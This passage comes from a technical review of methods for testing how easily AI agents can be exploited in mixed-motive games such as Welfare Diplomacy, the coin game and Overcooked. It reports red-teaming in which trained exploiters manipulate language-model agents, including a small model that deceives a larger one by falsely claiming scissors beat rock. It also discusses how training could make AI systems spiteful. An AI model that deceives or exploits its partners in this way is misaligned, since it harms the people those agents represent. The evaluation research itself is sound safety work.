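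Later papers use the same method and try to tighten the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which trains policies for very large groups of agents, builds three exploiters by different methods and reports the largest gain. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, checks its exploiter on a smaller auction with a known answer. It takes a reading of zero in the full auction to mean that exploitability is too small to measure, but says the result is "not a Nash certificate". This assumes the exploiter searches the full auction as effectively as the smaller one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains an exploiter against an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiter wins about 0.25 units per round from later versions of the agent, and the paper notes that an optimal exploiter might win more.

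In mixed-motive games, the tester also has to decide whether to reward the learner for its own payoff or for the agent's losses, and has to find the maximin value v. If the tester estimates v by training partners against a cautious policy, they may miss that policy's worst partner and overestimate v, and the estimated shortfall is then no longer a lower bound. Reporting the lowest payoff found is safer, because the true worst case is at least as bad.

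### Welfare Diplomacy

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known test of exploiters against language models in a mixed-motive game. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power. They negotiate in private, then simultaneously order their military units to move. Supply centres on the map support these units, and the first player to hold 18 centres wins. Only one player can win, so lasting cooperation among all seven is impossible.

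Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules of Diplomacy. After each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to its supply centres minus its units, so a player with six centres and two units earns four points. The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to maximise its own points, and nobody wins or loses. Disarming now earns a player more points, but it also tempts the neighbours to invade.

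They proved that in a simplified version of the game, players can disarm early and no one gains by rearming, as long as the others jointly retaliate against an attacker. The earlier the players disarm, the more points they all earn and the more they depend on that retaliation. An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself might still fail to retaliate, so they tested for this separately.

Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a single language model play all seven powers in each game. They tested six models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and most games lasted ten years. GPT-4 had the highest welfare, and several models did no better than random play. The researchers then replaced one or two players with exploiters. An exploiter began by playing like the GPT-4 agent. Once the others were down to ten units, or after three years, it switched to a policy trained for conquest in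 ordinary Diplomacy. When it held more than ten centres, or with two years left, it switched back, disarmed and collected points. Prompting language models to exploit the others had worked much less well.

For a set 𝒞 of possible teams of exploiters, they measured exploitability as

E = max over teams C in 𝒞 of min over members i of C of [uᵢ(C exploits) − uᵢ(nobody exploits)],

where uᵢ is player i's welfare points per year. The expression in brackets is what one member gains by exploiting. The minimum gives a team the gain of its least successful member, and the maximum picks the best team. If two partners gained 4 and 1, their team would score 1. A positive score means that some team had a plan that paid off for every member.

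A single exploiter could profit from the other players. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but scored lower, because they had to share it and the formula counts the less successful one. The exploiters were also not designed to work together, so the lower score doesn't show that the agents resisted pairs better. In the game records, agents disarmed next to openly aggressive neighbours, failed to organise a joint defence, and kept attributing peaceful motives to the exploiters long after the attacks began. Mukobi and colleagues concluded that their agents could sometimes cooperate but could not punish defectors.

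They ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The exploiters followed a fixed script, and a better script might have gained more. The score also leaves out the victims' losses, so a player that destroyed its neighbour but ended up worse off itself would get a negative score.

The models in this experiment are now several generations old. *DSGBench* (2025) included the game in a wider set of strategy tests for language models. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) used the game in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* to study how translation errors affect negotiations between copies of a newer model, Gemma 4. They measured welfare, failed orders and clashes between units, none of which would show whether Gemma 4 deters an exploiter.

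### Selfish and spiteful exploiters

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) later used trained exploiters in simpler games. In one game, two players divide coins over several rounds. In each round, private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine which player values a coin at 10 and which values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Both do best over time if they are honest and the player who values the coins more takes them all.

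Piche and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its own payoff against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, with its reasoning set to low. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the larger one. Among other tricks, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single training run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

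They also trained agents to cooperate but punish greed, using a method called Advantage Alignment that takes account of how an agent's actions affect the other player's learning. A new learner trained against one of these agents found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

That learner was selfish, so its cooperation shows only that exploiting the agent did not raise the learner's own payoff. If the agent plays tit-for-tat in ten rounds of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the best selfish partner cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, which gives the partner 32 and the agent 27. A spiteful partner defects throughout, which reduces the agent's payoff to 9 and its own to 14. The agent's shortfall is still only 1, because no policy can guarantee more than 10 over ten rounds.

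Piche and colleagues also paired their agents with greedy ones in the coin game. This is closer to a test of spite, because claiming every coin leaves the other player with as little as possible in that round. The average payoffs per round were as follows.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
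| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy agent that exploited a cooperator gained only 0.7 more than it would have from mutual cooperation, but the cooperator's payoff fell by 32.4. A tester who measured only the exploiter's gain would have found almost nothing wrong. The Advantage Alignment agents did nearly as well against greedy agents as greedy agents do against each other, although two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents instead of cooperative ones.

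Piche and colleagues relied on such tests because a worst-case guarantee is "not straightforward to define in general-sum games", which include all mixed-motive games. The maximin value provides one definition, but it can be hard to calculate and, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, may guarantee only a low payoff.

The shortfall and the exploiter's gain support different safety claims. The claim that a negotiating agent protects its customer depends on how much she can lose, whether or not anyone profits. The lowest payoff that a partner can force on the agent measures this, provided that the payoff reflects her interests. The claim that the agent does not reward exploiters depends on the exploiter's gain. This second claim matters most to a company that deploys many copies of one agent, since a profitable trick against one copy is likely to attract more exploiters. Neither figure shows whether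 the agent treats well-meaning partners fairly.

Some robustness tests consider only selfish opponents. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) measures an agent's payoff in mixed-motive games against a best response that breaks ties in the agent's favour. If the buyer earned 4 instead of 1 for refusing a delivery, it would be indifferent between accepting and refusing. The trusting seller would then score 4 under this rule, even though an equally selfish buyer could leave it with 0.

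### Would a partner ruin itself to hurt the agent?

One objection to searching for the lowest payoff is that the partner it finds may not exist in practice. Few buyers would give up 3 to make a seller lose 4, and an agent that prepares for such buyers by always asking for a deposit loses 1 on every ordinary sale. Evidence about people partly supports the objection. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that a general desire to inflict large losses on others is rare in humans. But a desire to punish perceived wrongdoing is ubiquitous, and people sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. A partner that believes it was cheated by the agent may therefore accept losses that an ordinary buyer would not.

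Macé and colleagues also describe ways that training could make AI systems spiteful. If developers select the agent with the highest score in a group, lowering the others' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own. Spite can serve as a commitment, because others may give in to an agent that they think will fight even when fighting harms it. An AI could also learn vengefulness by imitating people. These are arguments about what training might produce, not observations of spiteful systems.

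A partner that seems to ruin itself may also have reasons that the payoff table leaves out. The buyer could be working for a rival of the seller. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* notes that a blockchain attacker may profit elsewhere from damage that looks irrational within one application. It also predicts that some "trolls" will pay small sums to annoy others. Security researchers allow for such cases by including "Byzantine" players, whose motives they do not try to model. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic models of cryptocurrency security, describes systems that mix Byzantine and selfish players.

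A spiteful partner can also harm others while giving up little itself. In Bitcoin's Lightning Network, a payment can pass through a chain of intermediaries, each of whom sets money aside until the payment completes. A recipient who stops responding can lock up the funds of everyone on the path. The damage grows with the length of the path, while the recipient gives up only its own payment.

The griefing factor measures how efficient such an attack is, by dividing the victim's loss by the attacker's. For the buyer who refuses delivery, it is 4/3. A tester can calculate this without knowing why anyone would attack. It also gives the strength of spite needed to make the attack worthwhile. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) models a spiteful player as maximising its own profit minus a weighted share of its competitors'. With one competitor, this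 becomes

P(x) − λA(x),

where λ is 0 for a selfish partner and grows with spite. The buyer gets 4 − 4λ by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it refuses once λ exceeds 3/4, the inverse of the griefing factor. At λ = 1, the target is the payoff gap that Guo and colleagues used to train their adversaries.

A partner may also be malicious only under some conditions. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024) models players who pursue their own payoff until it reaches a threshold and then turn malicious. An agent that knows it faces such a player can do better than its maximin value, so planning for unlimited malice would be too cautious.

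Testers can meet the objection by finding the agent's lowest payoff against partners that give up no more than a set amount c of their own best possible payoff. A buyer that refuses a fraction r of deliveries gives up 3r on average and lowers the trusting seller's payoff by 4r, so a limit c of up to 3 lets the buyer reduce the seller's payoff to 4 − 4c/3. The seller falls below its guaranteed 2 once c exceeds 1.5. To do the most harm within such a limit, a partner may have to act at random, as this buyer does, which is never necessary without a limit.

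For an agent that trades with ordinary firms, a small budget is probably realistic, and a tester who is unsure can report results for several budgets. But if a security claim says that no buyer can push the seller below 2, one buyer willing to lose 3 makes it false, so the test has to include such buyers even if they are rare.

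## Why an agent that is hard to exploit can still do harm

An agent can protect its own payoff while greatly reducing its partner's. Suppose a tester compares three agents over ten rounds of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma: one that always defects, one that plays tit-for-tat and one that always cooperates. For each agent, the tester looks for the partner that gives it the lowest payoff, then for the partner that gives the lowest joint welfare. The average results per round are as follows.

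| Evaluated agent | Agent's lowest payoff | Lowest joint welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 5 |

The columns rank the agents in opposite orders, although all six figures come from play with a partner that always defects. With that partner, the agent that always defects gets 1 per round and the partner also gets 1, for a sum of 2. The agent that always cooperates gets 0 and the partner gets 5, for a sum of 5. In both cases, any cooperation by the partner would raise both the agent's payoff and the sum.

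As in the earlier example, this partner leaves tit-for-tat with 9 points, because the agent gets 0 only in the first round. No other partner can push its score lower. After the first round, tit-for-tat cooperates only if the partner cooperated in the round before, so the agent must earn 3 or 5 points before it can get another 0. Joint welfare is 5 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, a total of 23. No partner can make this total lower either, because tit-for-tat always cooperates in the first round, a round in which it cooperates is worth at least 5 to the pair, and no round is worth less than 2. Over n rounds, the agent averages 1 − 1/n points per round and the pair averages 2 + 3/n, so in a long game tit-for-tat's lead over the permanent defector in joint welfare per round almost disappears.

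An agent can guarantee itself 1 per round, so the exploitability of the three agents is 0, 0.1 and 1. The permanent defector has the best possible score, 0, but no partner can earn more than 1 per round against it, and a partner that always cooperates earns nothing.

The agent that scores best in the second column lets any partner exploit it, and all 5 of the pair's points then go to the partner. This is a good reason not to choose an agent by joint welfare alone, but the column still correctly measures how much value a partner can make the pair lose. Exploiting the cooperator moves value from one player to the other and reduces the total from 6 to 5, whereas mutual defection reduces it to 2. A tester who wants to know how much the agent's owner could lose needs the first column instead.

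A tester could also record the payoff of whichever player does worse. Always defecting then scores 0, because a cooperating partner gets nothing, and always cooperating scores 0 because it gets nothing against a defector. Tit-for-tat scores 0.9, since it never averages less than that and its partner never averages less than 1.3. This third ranking penalises an agent both for exploiting its partner and for being exploited.

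### The exploitability welfare frontier

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, calculate an exploitability welfare frontier, which gives the highest joint welfare players can reach when none of them can gain more than ε by changing its own policy. They call this gain exploitability and count only the larger of the two players' gains, whereas the deviation gain used above adds them.

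Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs between 0 and 1.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The players can coordinate through a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that determines which of them should cooperate and which should defect. Before seeing the signal, each player must decide whether to follow it.

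Let p be the probability that both cooperate and q the probability that exactly one does, with each player equally likely to be the one. Otherwise both defect. Joint welfare is then

W = 1.2p + 1.0q + 0.4(1 − p − q) = 0.4 + 0.8p + 0.6q.

The most profitable deviation is to defect whatever the signal. It gains a player 0.4 when both would have cooperated, and 0.2 when that player alone would have cooperated, which happens with probability q/2. The deviation gain is therefore

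ε = 0.4p + 0.1q.

Lone cooperation adds 6 units of welfare per unit of temptation, while mutual cooperation adds only 2, so the players should use lone cooperation first. With no temptation allowed, both defect and joint welfare is 0.4. At ε = 0.1, the players can toss the coin every time (q = 1), and joint welfare is 1.0. To raise welfare further, they have to replace lone cooperation with mutual cooperation, which adds 0.2 to welfare for every 0.3 of extra temptation. Joint welfare reaches its maximum of 1.2 at ε = 0.4, when both always cooperate.

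Thus, if the deviation gain must be zero, the pair loses two thirds of the welfare it could have, and a tolerance of 0.1 recovers three quarters of that loss. The frontier's steep start is a feature of this game. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone, cooperation is an equilibrium, so the frontier is flat. Liu and colleagues prove that the slope can be zero in some games and arbitrarily steep in others.

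They also consider what players could gain by changing policy together. Under mutual defection, neither player can gain alone, but each would gain 0.4 if both switched to cooperation. Under the coin toss, each player averages 0.5 and would gain 0.1 if both switched to cooperation. A single player who switched to always defecting would also gain 0.1. The coin toss has the smallest maximum gain when changes by single players and by pairs both count. Mutual defection looks perfectly stable only because the usual measure ignores what players could gain by switching together.

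The frontier describes a joint strategy, but a tester usually has one frozen agent. Suppose the agent cooperates half the time, as the coin toss requires, but its partner ignores the coin and always defects. The agent averages 0.1 when it could have guaranteed 0.2 by defecting, so its shortfall is 0.1. An agent that always cooperates has a shortfall of 0.2, while the deviation gain for two such agents is 0.4. A tester therefore can't use the frontier to determine one agent's exploitability. The frontier is more useful to someone who designs the policies on both sides or wants to know how much welfare any pair could reach under a given limit.

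### Penalising exploitation and waste separately

A developer who trained an agent only to have low exploitability could end up with the permanent defector. Arumugam and colleagues designed Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization to avoid this by training the agent to maximise

J = u − λₑe − λ꜀c − λₓx.

Here u is the agent's payoff with ordinary partners, the λs are weights, and e, c and x are the penalties mentioned earlier for exploitability, collusion and harm to others (the externality cost). To estimate e, they average the amounts by which each aggressive script's payoff exceeds a fair payoff. To estimate c, they measure how often the agent joins collusive scripts in harmful coordination.

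In the auction game, two bidders compete over six rounds for items worth 2 or 4 to each of them, and can bid 1, 2 or 3. The aggressive script always bids 3, and the collusive script bids low. The externality cost in this game is allocative inefficiency, which arises when an item goes to the bidder who values it less.

In one negotiation game, each side asks for a share of 10 points, and both get nothing if the requests add up to more than 10. Two aggressive scripts ask for 7 and 8 points respectively. An agent that gives in asks for 3 or 2 and always reaches a deal, but the scripts get 2 or 3 points more than an even split. An agent that always asks for 5 never reaches a deal with either script, so both sides get nothing. This second agent can't be exploited in this test, but its breakdown rate, which serves as the externality cost here, is 100%.

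"Worst for Whom" trained two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B. Each model first learned from demonstrations by scripted players and then received the full training. Each cell in the table gives the exploit score followed by the externality cost, and lower is better for both.

| Game and model | Base model | After demonstrations | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, Qwen | 0.042, 0.490 | 0.250, 0.344 | 0.125, 0.255 |
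| Auction, Gemma | 0.146, 0.380 | 0.000, 0.208 | 0.021, 0.208 |
| Negotiation over one issue, Qwen | 1.50, 0.70 | 2.00, 0.57 | 0.00, 0.60 |
| Negotiation over three items, Gemma | 0.06, 0.70 | 6.03, 0.56 | 0.14, 0.60 |

In the auctions, the base Qwen model was the hardest of the three Qwen versions to exploit but had the highest externality cost of all six models. A tester who looked only at exploit scores would have preferred it to the fully trained version, which had about half the externality cost. In the negotiations, Gemma's base version likewise conceded almost nothing but failed to reach a deal 70% of the time. The demonstrations made it more agreeable and much easier to exploit, and full training then removed most of that weakness while keeping some of the extra deals.

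The other two rows show that the two goals do not always conflict. Gemma improved on both measures in the auctions, and so did Qwen in the negotiation over one issue. A tester can therefore infer little about the externality cost from an exploit score, and has to measure both.

It is less clear that the penalties for collusion and externality caused any of the improvement. The training method makes several attempts at the same game and scores each one relative to the group's average. If every attempt carries the same penalty K, it cancels out:

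(u − K) − average(u − K) = u − average(u).

Arumugam and colleagues noticed this problem and recalculated the exploitability penalty for each attempt. They don't describe doing the same for the other two penalties, which their algorithm appears to share across attempts. If so, those penalties had no effect on what the models learned, and the lower externality costs came from the demonstrations or from the pursuit of payoff.

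The exploit scores also come from narrow tests. The auction score is based on one scripted adversary and the negotiation scores on two. A trained adversary might do much better, and the paper describes the score as an advantage within the pool, not the worst case. Standard errors for exploit scores were between 0.02 and 0.05, so Qwen's score of 0.042 may not differ from zero. The main negotiation results use a different game for each model, chosen to suit it. When Qwen negotiated over three items, full training raised its exploit score from 0.78 to 2.86.

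The externality cost measures only inefficiency or breakdown, so it doesn't show what happened to a bystander, such as a consumer who pays more because two bidders colluded. The collusion measure is also weak in negotiation, because the only "collusive" script there asks for a fair split. Models of about four billion parameters may behave differently from the much larger ones that companies deploy as agents.

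### When two fair agents punish each other

An agent can resist exploitation by punishing partners that break its rules, but a partner may be following different rules. Suppose two players repeat the earlier bargaining game from Stastny and colleagues, in which agreeing on the first plan gives payoffs of (4, 1), agreeing on the second gives (2, 2), and disagreeing gives both players nothing. The agent insists on the first plan because the total payoff is higher, and its partner insists on the second because neither player gets less than 2.

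Each player also has a punishment ready in case the other departs from the fair plan. The harshest punishment holds the other player to its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff that one player can impose on another who responds as well as possible. If the players don't randomise, the agent punishes by insisting on the first plan, which limits its partner to 1 instead of 2. The partner punishes by insisting on the second plan, which limits the agent to 2 instead of 4. The players were already making these choices, so the punishments change nothing. Both get 0 in every round, which is below the minimax payoffs of 2 for the agent and 1 for its partner.

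Stastny and colleagues prove a more general version for repeated games in which two standards of fairness recommend incompatible policies. Eventually, one player does something that the other's standard forbids. The second player starts to punish, which the first player sees as a violation of its own standard, so it punishes too. From then on, neither player gets more than its minimax payoff. The proof shows that such policies exist and that each is the best possible under its own standard, but not that every pair of agents with different standards will end up this way.

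Both agents in the example are hard to exploit in the equilibrium sense, because a partner with the same standard as either agent cannot gain by deviating. They do not punish each other out of malice, and either would do better by giving in. The agent would get 2 by accepting the second plan, and the partner would get 1 by accepting the first.

Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning agents in a game where two players collect coins on a grid. The players must pick up some coins together. Collecting only these gives the highest total, but one player benefits more. A player can pick up the other coins alone, and an agent that dislikes inequality will let the disadvantaged player take some of them. The agents learned one policy for cooperating under a single standard and another for punishing defectors. They sometimes classified a partner's attempt at fairness as defection.

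Each pair's score could range from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result under either standard). Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that disliked inequality scored 0.95. When the first player maximised the total and the second disliked inequality, the score fell to 0.12. With the roles reversed, it was 0.92, so the difference in standards caused cooperation to break down almost completely in only one of the two arrangements.

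Replacing the second player in the worst pairing with an agent that could accept either standard raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69. But such an agent ends up following whichever standard a stubborn partner insists on, even if the partner chose it to get a higher payoff. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation. An agent that never yields to a self-serving idea of fairness will also refuse some sincere ones, unless it can tell them apart.

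### The cost of treating every game as zero-sum

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that protects its own payoff also holds down its opponent's. In other games, these are separate policies. The maximin rule protects the agent's own payoff, while the minimax rule chooses the policy that puts the lowest ceiling on the other player's payoff. Hargreaves Heap and Seven examined what happens when players apply each rule in games where both can gain.

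They found that such caution need not lower a player's own payoff, though they expected readers to assume it would. In one of their examples, each player ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the row player's rank is listed first.

| | Column plays x | Column plays y | Column plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x** | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
| **Row plays y** | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
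| **Row plays z** | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

A player's worst payoff is 1 with x, 3 with y and 4 with z, so a player following the maximin rule chooses z. If both players choose z, each gets 6. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to play y, which gives each 5. Two players who guard against the worst therefore do better than two who play their best responses to each other.

The minimax rule leads to a different choice. Choosing x allows the other player to get as much as 9, choosing z allows 7, and choosing y allows only 5. A player who wants to limit the other's payoff therefore chooses y. Two such players get 5 each and miss the mutual benefit that self-protection still allows in this game.

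The difference is larger in another of their games, where the players can randomise. Two maximin players average 6.125 each, two players in equilibrium average 5.75, and two minimax players average 4.5.

If both players use minimax policies, each does no better than it would in the equilibrium that is worst for it. A minimax policy minimises the most that the other player can get. In equilibrium, the other player best-responds to some policy, so it gets at least that minimum. By contrast, Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that maximin play can beat every equilibrium in a substantial range of games, provided that each player has at least two actions and one of them has at least three. The opposite is also common. Across all symmetric games with three actions and ranked outcomes, neither maximin nor equilibrium play is better on balance.

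They compare against equilibrium play, which can itself be poor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the maximin policy, the minimax policy and the only equilibrium policy. By their standard, zero-sum reasoning loses nothing there, even though both players would do better by cooperating. In the earlier film game, if the wife and husband both follow their maximin policies, they meet at each film with probability 2/9. Each has an expected payoff of 2/3, compared with 1.5 if they toss a coin to choose a film and go together.

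These results mean that a tester cannot tell from a low shortfall alone whether an agent avoids risky deals or keeps its partners weak. The two kinds of agent can look identical in a zero-sum test. To tell them apart, the tester has to use a game in which protecting oneself and suppressing the other require different actions, and record the partner's payoff as well.

### Training for both robustness and cooperation

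An agent can, in principle, be both hard to exploit and a good partner. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) describes a rival strategy as one whose long-term payoff is never lower than the other player's. Always defecting meets this condition, so an unbeatable agent may still be a bad partner. A friendly rival meets it and also sustains mutual cooperation. According to *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), tit-for-tat can be a friendly rival in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if nobody makes a mistake. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, and each gets an average payoff of 2.5 instead of 3. Friendly rivals that cope with mistakes need a longer memory.

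Ordinary training does not lead language models to such policies. Piche and colleagues trained models from several families to maximise their own payoffs while playing against themselves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of splitting items, and the coin game with messages described earlier. In all three games, the models ended up with the payoffs of greedy play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started above that level and gradually fell to it, so training removed whatever cooperative habits the models had at the start.

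Advantage Alignment, the method that Piche and colleagues used to train more cooperative agents, changes how strongly training reinforces each action. Let aₜ be the agent's advantage in round t, meaning how much better its action turned out for it than expected, and let pₜ be the same quantity for its partner. Ordinary training reinforces the action in proportion to aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

aₜ + βγpₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏaₖ, with the sum taken over all earlier rounds k.

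The factor γ gives less weight to older rounds, and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum is positive if recent rounds went well for the agent and negative if they went badly, so training favours actions that help a partner who has treated the agent well and hurt one who has treated it badly. Agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with themselves averaged 2.96 per round with the extra term and 1 without it.

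In the item-splitting game, both players know what each item is worth to each of them, and the best joint result gives every item to the player who values it more. The average payoffs per round were as follows.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 109.8 | 219.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 | 82.5 | 165.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 | 86.5 | 168.5 |
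| Unconditional cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 | 141.7 | 210.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 | 236.7 |

The Advantage Alignment agents reached about 86% of the highest possible joint welfare with each other. Against greedy agents, they did almost as well as they would have done by being greedy themselves. This is good evidence that training can produce agents that are both cooperative and hard to exploit.

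With a greedy partner, however, the reversal from the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma appears again. The unconditional cooperator scores less than the Advantage Alignment agent (68.3 against 82.0), but the pair's total is higher (210.0 against 168.5). Punishment lowers joint welfare for as long as the partner stays greedy. It helps by changing the partner's incentives, since a greedy agent gets 86.5 against an agent that punishes and could get much more by cooperating. A selfish learner can discover this, as the one in the coin game did, but a fixed or spiteful partner will not respond.

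The last row of the table also shows that robust agents can take advantage of generous ones. The Advantage Alignment agents earned 134.0 from unconditional cooperators and left them with 102.7. In the coin game, they earned 44.9 and left trained cooperators with 37.1. A test with greedy partners and copies of the agent would miss this behaviour.

The training produced successful agents only from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3 7B in the coin game, all three runs failed and the model began to produce malformed text. Asking a model to play tit-for-tat, without any training, worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the other two games.

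Advantage Alignment also needs access to the partner's rewards, but only during training. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need this access, in which the agent switches between a cooperative policy and a defecting one. In three simple repeated games, the agent played with a learner that used a standard algorithm and had failed to cooperate with copies of itself. By the end of training, the agent used its cooperative policy nearly all the time, and the combined payoffs approached the best possible. The agent had no prior training and could not communicate with the learner. As with Advantage Alignment, the result depends on a partner that pursues its own payoff and can learn that cooperation increases it.

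## Partners that lower joint welfare

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the lowest joint welfare that a partner could cause differed from agent to agent, which made it a useful measure. In many cooperative tasks, however, a partner can ruin the result by itself through sabotage, meaning behaviour that lowers the result whatever the evaluated agent does. For example, if one cook blocks the only door to a kitchen, the other cook can't serve anything, however skilled they are. A tester who searches for the partner that minimises joint welfare in this task will find one that blocks the door, give every agent a score of 0 and learn nothing about how well any of them cooperates.

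Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, saw a version of this problem in Overcooked, a game in which two players share a score for serving soups. They trained an adversary to choose partners for an AI cook. When the adversary's only goal was a low score for the pair, it mostly chose from one small group of weak partners, including one that stood still in a corner. All the available partners came from a model of cooperative play, so a search for the lowest score can find a useless partner even when no partner was designed to sabotage the game.

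A safety claim may have to cover saboteurs as well, but a test of cooperation needs partners with whom cooperation is possible.

### Cooperative regret

One remedy is to compare the agent's result with the best result that anyone could have achieved with the same partner. Let V(x, a) be the average joint result when partner x plays with agent a, and let V*(x) be the average when x plays with the best possible agent for it. The evaluated agent's cooperative regret with x is

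V*(x) − V(x, a).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the agent does as well with partner x as any agent could. If the partner is a cook who blocks the door, no agent can serve a meal, so V* is 0 and every agent's regret is 0.

Suppose the highest possible score in a kitchen is 100. A tester compares a flexible agent, which adjusts to its partner, with a rigid one, which always carries ingredients around the counter.

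| Partner | Best possible score | Flexible agent's score | Rigid agent's score | Flexible agent's regret | Rigid agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes ingredients over the counter | 90 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Expects a secret signal | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If only the first two partners are available, searching for the lowest score selects the one that blocks the door, and the two agents look identical. The rigid agent's weakness becomes obvious if the search is for the highest regret instead, because that selects the partner that passes ingredients over the counter.

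An agent can have high regret without being at fault. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they take different ones. Let success be worth 1. An agent that takes the first object with probability p has a regret of p with a partner that always takes the first object, and of 1 − p with a partner that always takes the second. The larger of these is at least 1/2, so no agent can have a worst-case regret below 1/2. A tester should therefore compare an agent's worst-case regret with the lowest that any agent could achieve.

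Maximising regret can still reward sabotage. In another of their examples, the agent chooses A or B and the partner chooses X or Y. With X, the pair gets 5 whatever the agent does. With Y, it gets 1 if the agent plays A and 0 if the agent plays B. An agent that plays A with probability p therefore has no regret with X and a regret of 1 − p with Y. Unless the agent always plays A, the partner that causes the most regret is the one that plays Y. The regret is genuine, because the agent could have played A, but even then the pair would have got only 1 instead of the 5 it gets with X.

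The partner in the last row of the kitchen table waits at the start for a secret signal, such as a plate put down twice. Researchers call this kind of signal a handshake. If the partner sees it, it cooks perfectly. Otherwise it blocks the door for the rest of the game. The best possible agent knows the signal and scores 100, so every agent that doesn't know it has a regret of 100, and regret again does not distinguish the flexible agent from the rigid one. Wang and colleagues note that earlier methods for generating varied partners rewarded them for working well with their own teammates and badly with others, and often produced partners that simply minimised other agents' results.

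### Requiring competent partners

ROTATE, the training method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a reward for competence. In the simplest version of this idea, the partner maximises

V*(x) − V(x, a) + λV*(x),

where the weight λ sets how much competence counts. In the game with X and Y, a partner that plays X scores 5λ and one that plays Y scores (1 − p) + λ, so any weight above 1/4 makes X the better choice.

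The weight also guarantees a minimum level of competence in general. Suppose the most competent partner could reach 100 with its best possible teammate, and the evaluated agent's lowest result with any partner is 0. The most competent partner scores at least 100λ on the new objective, because regret cannot be negative. The partner that maximises the objective must score at least as much, so

(1 + λ)V*(x) − V(x, a) ≥ 100λ.

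V(x, a) is at least 0, and therefore V*(x) ≥ 100λ/(1 + λ). A tester who requires partners that can reach 80 needs a weight of at least 4, since 400/5 = 80. For a highest result M, a lowest result m and a required competence K, the condition is

λ ≥ (K − m)/(M − K).

A smaller weight may be enough in a particular game, but the proof does not guarantee it. Raising the required competence from 90 to 99 raises the weight needed from 9 to 99, and at that weight regret has little influence on which partner the search selects.

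This requirement still allows the handshake, because the competence term covers only games that a partner plays from the start with its best possible teammate, and the partner that expects a signal never turns hostile in those games. With a weight of 4, it scores 100 + 400 = 500, the highest possible score, while the partner that passes ingredients over the counter scores at most 70 + 360 = 430.

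The same gap can appear without any secret signal. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef that cooks well in a narrow kitchen but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. Its best possible teammate keeps its distance, but once another agent triggers the stop, nobody can finish a dish. A designer might have added the stop for safety, or a search for high regret might have produced it. Wang and colleagues therefore apply "sabotage" to the training objective that rewards such behaviour, not to the behaviour itself. The test scores are equally uninformative in both cases.

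### Checking competence throughout the game

ROTATE handles both cases by also measuring competence in the middle of games. It interrupts games between the partner and the evaluated agent at random moments and lets the best possible teammate take over from the agent. It also interrupts games between the partner and its best teammate and lets the evaluated agent take over. The partner's score is the sum of the average regrets at these two kinds of moment, plus λ₁ times the best result still available in the agent's games and λ₂ times the best result still available in the best teammate's games.

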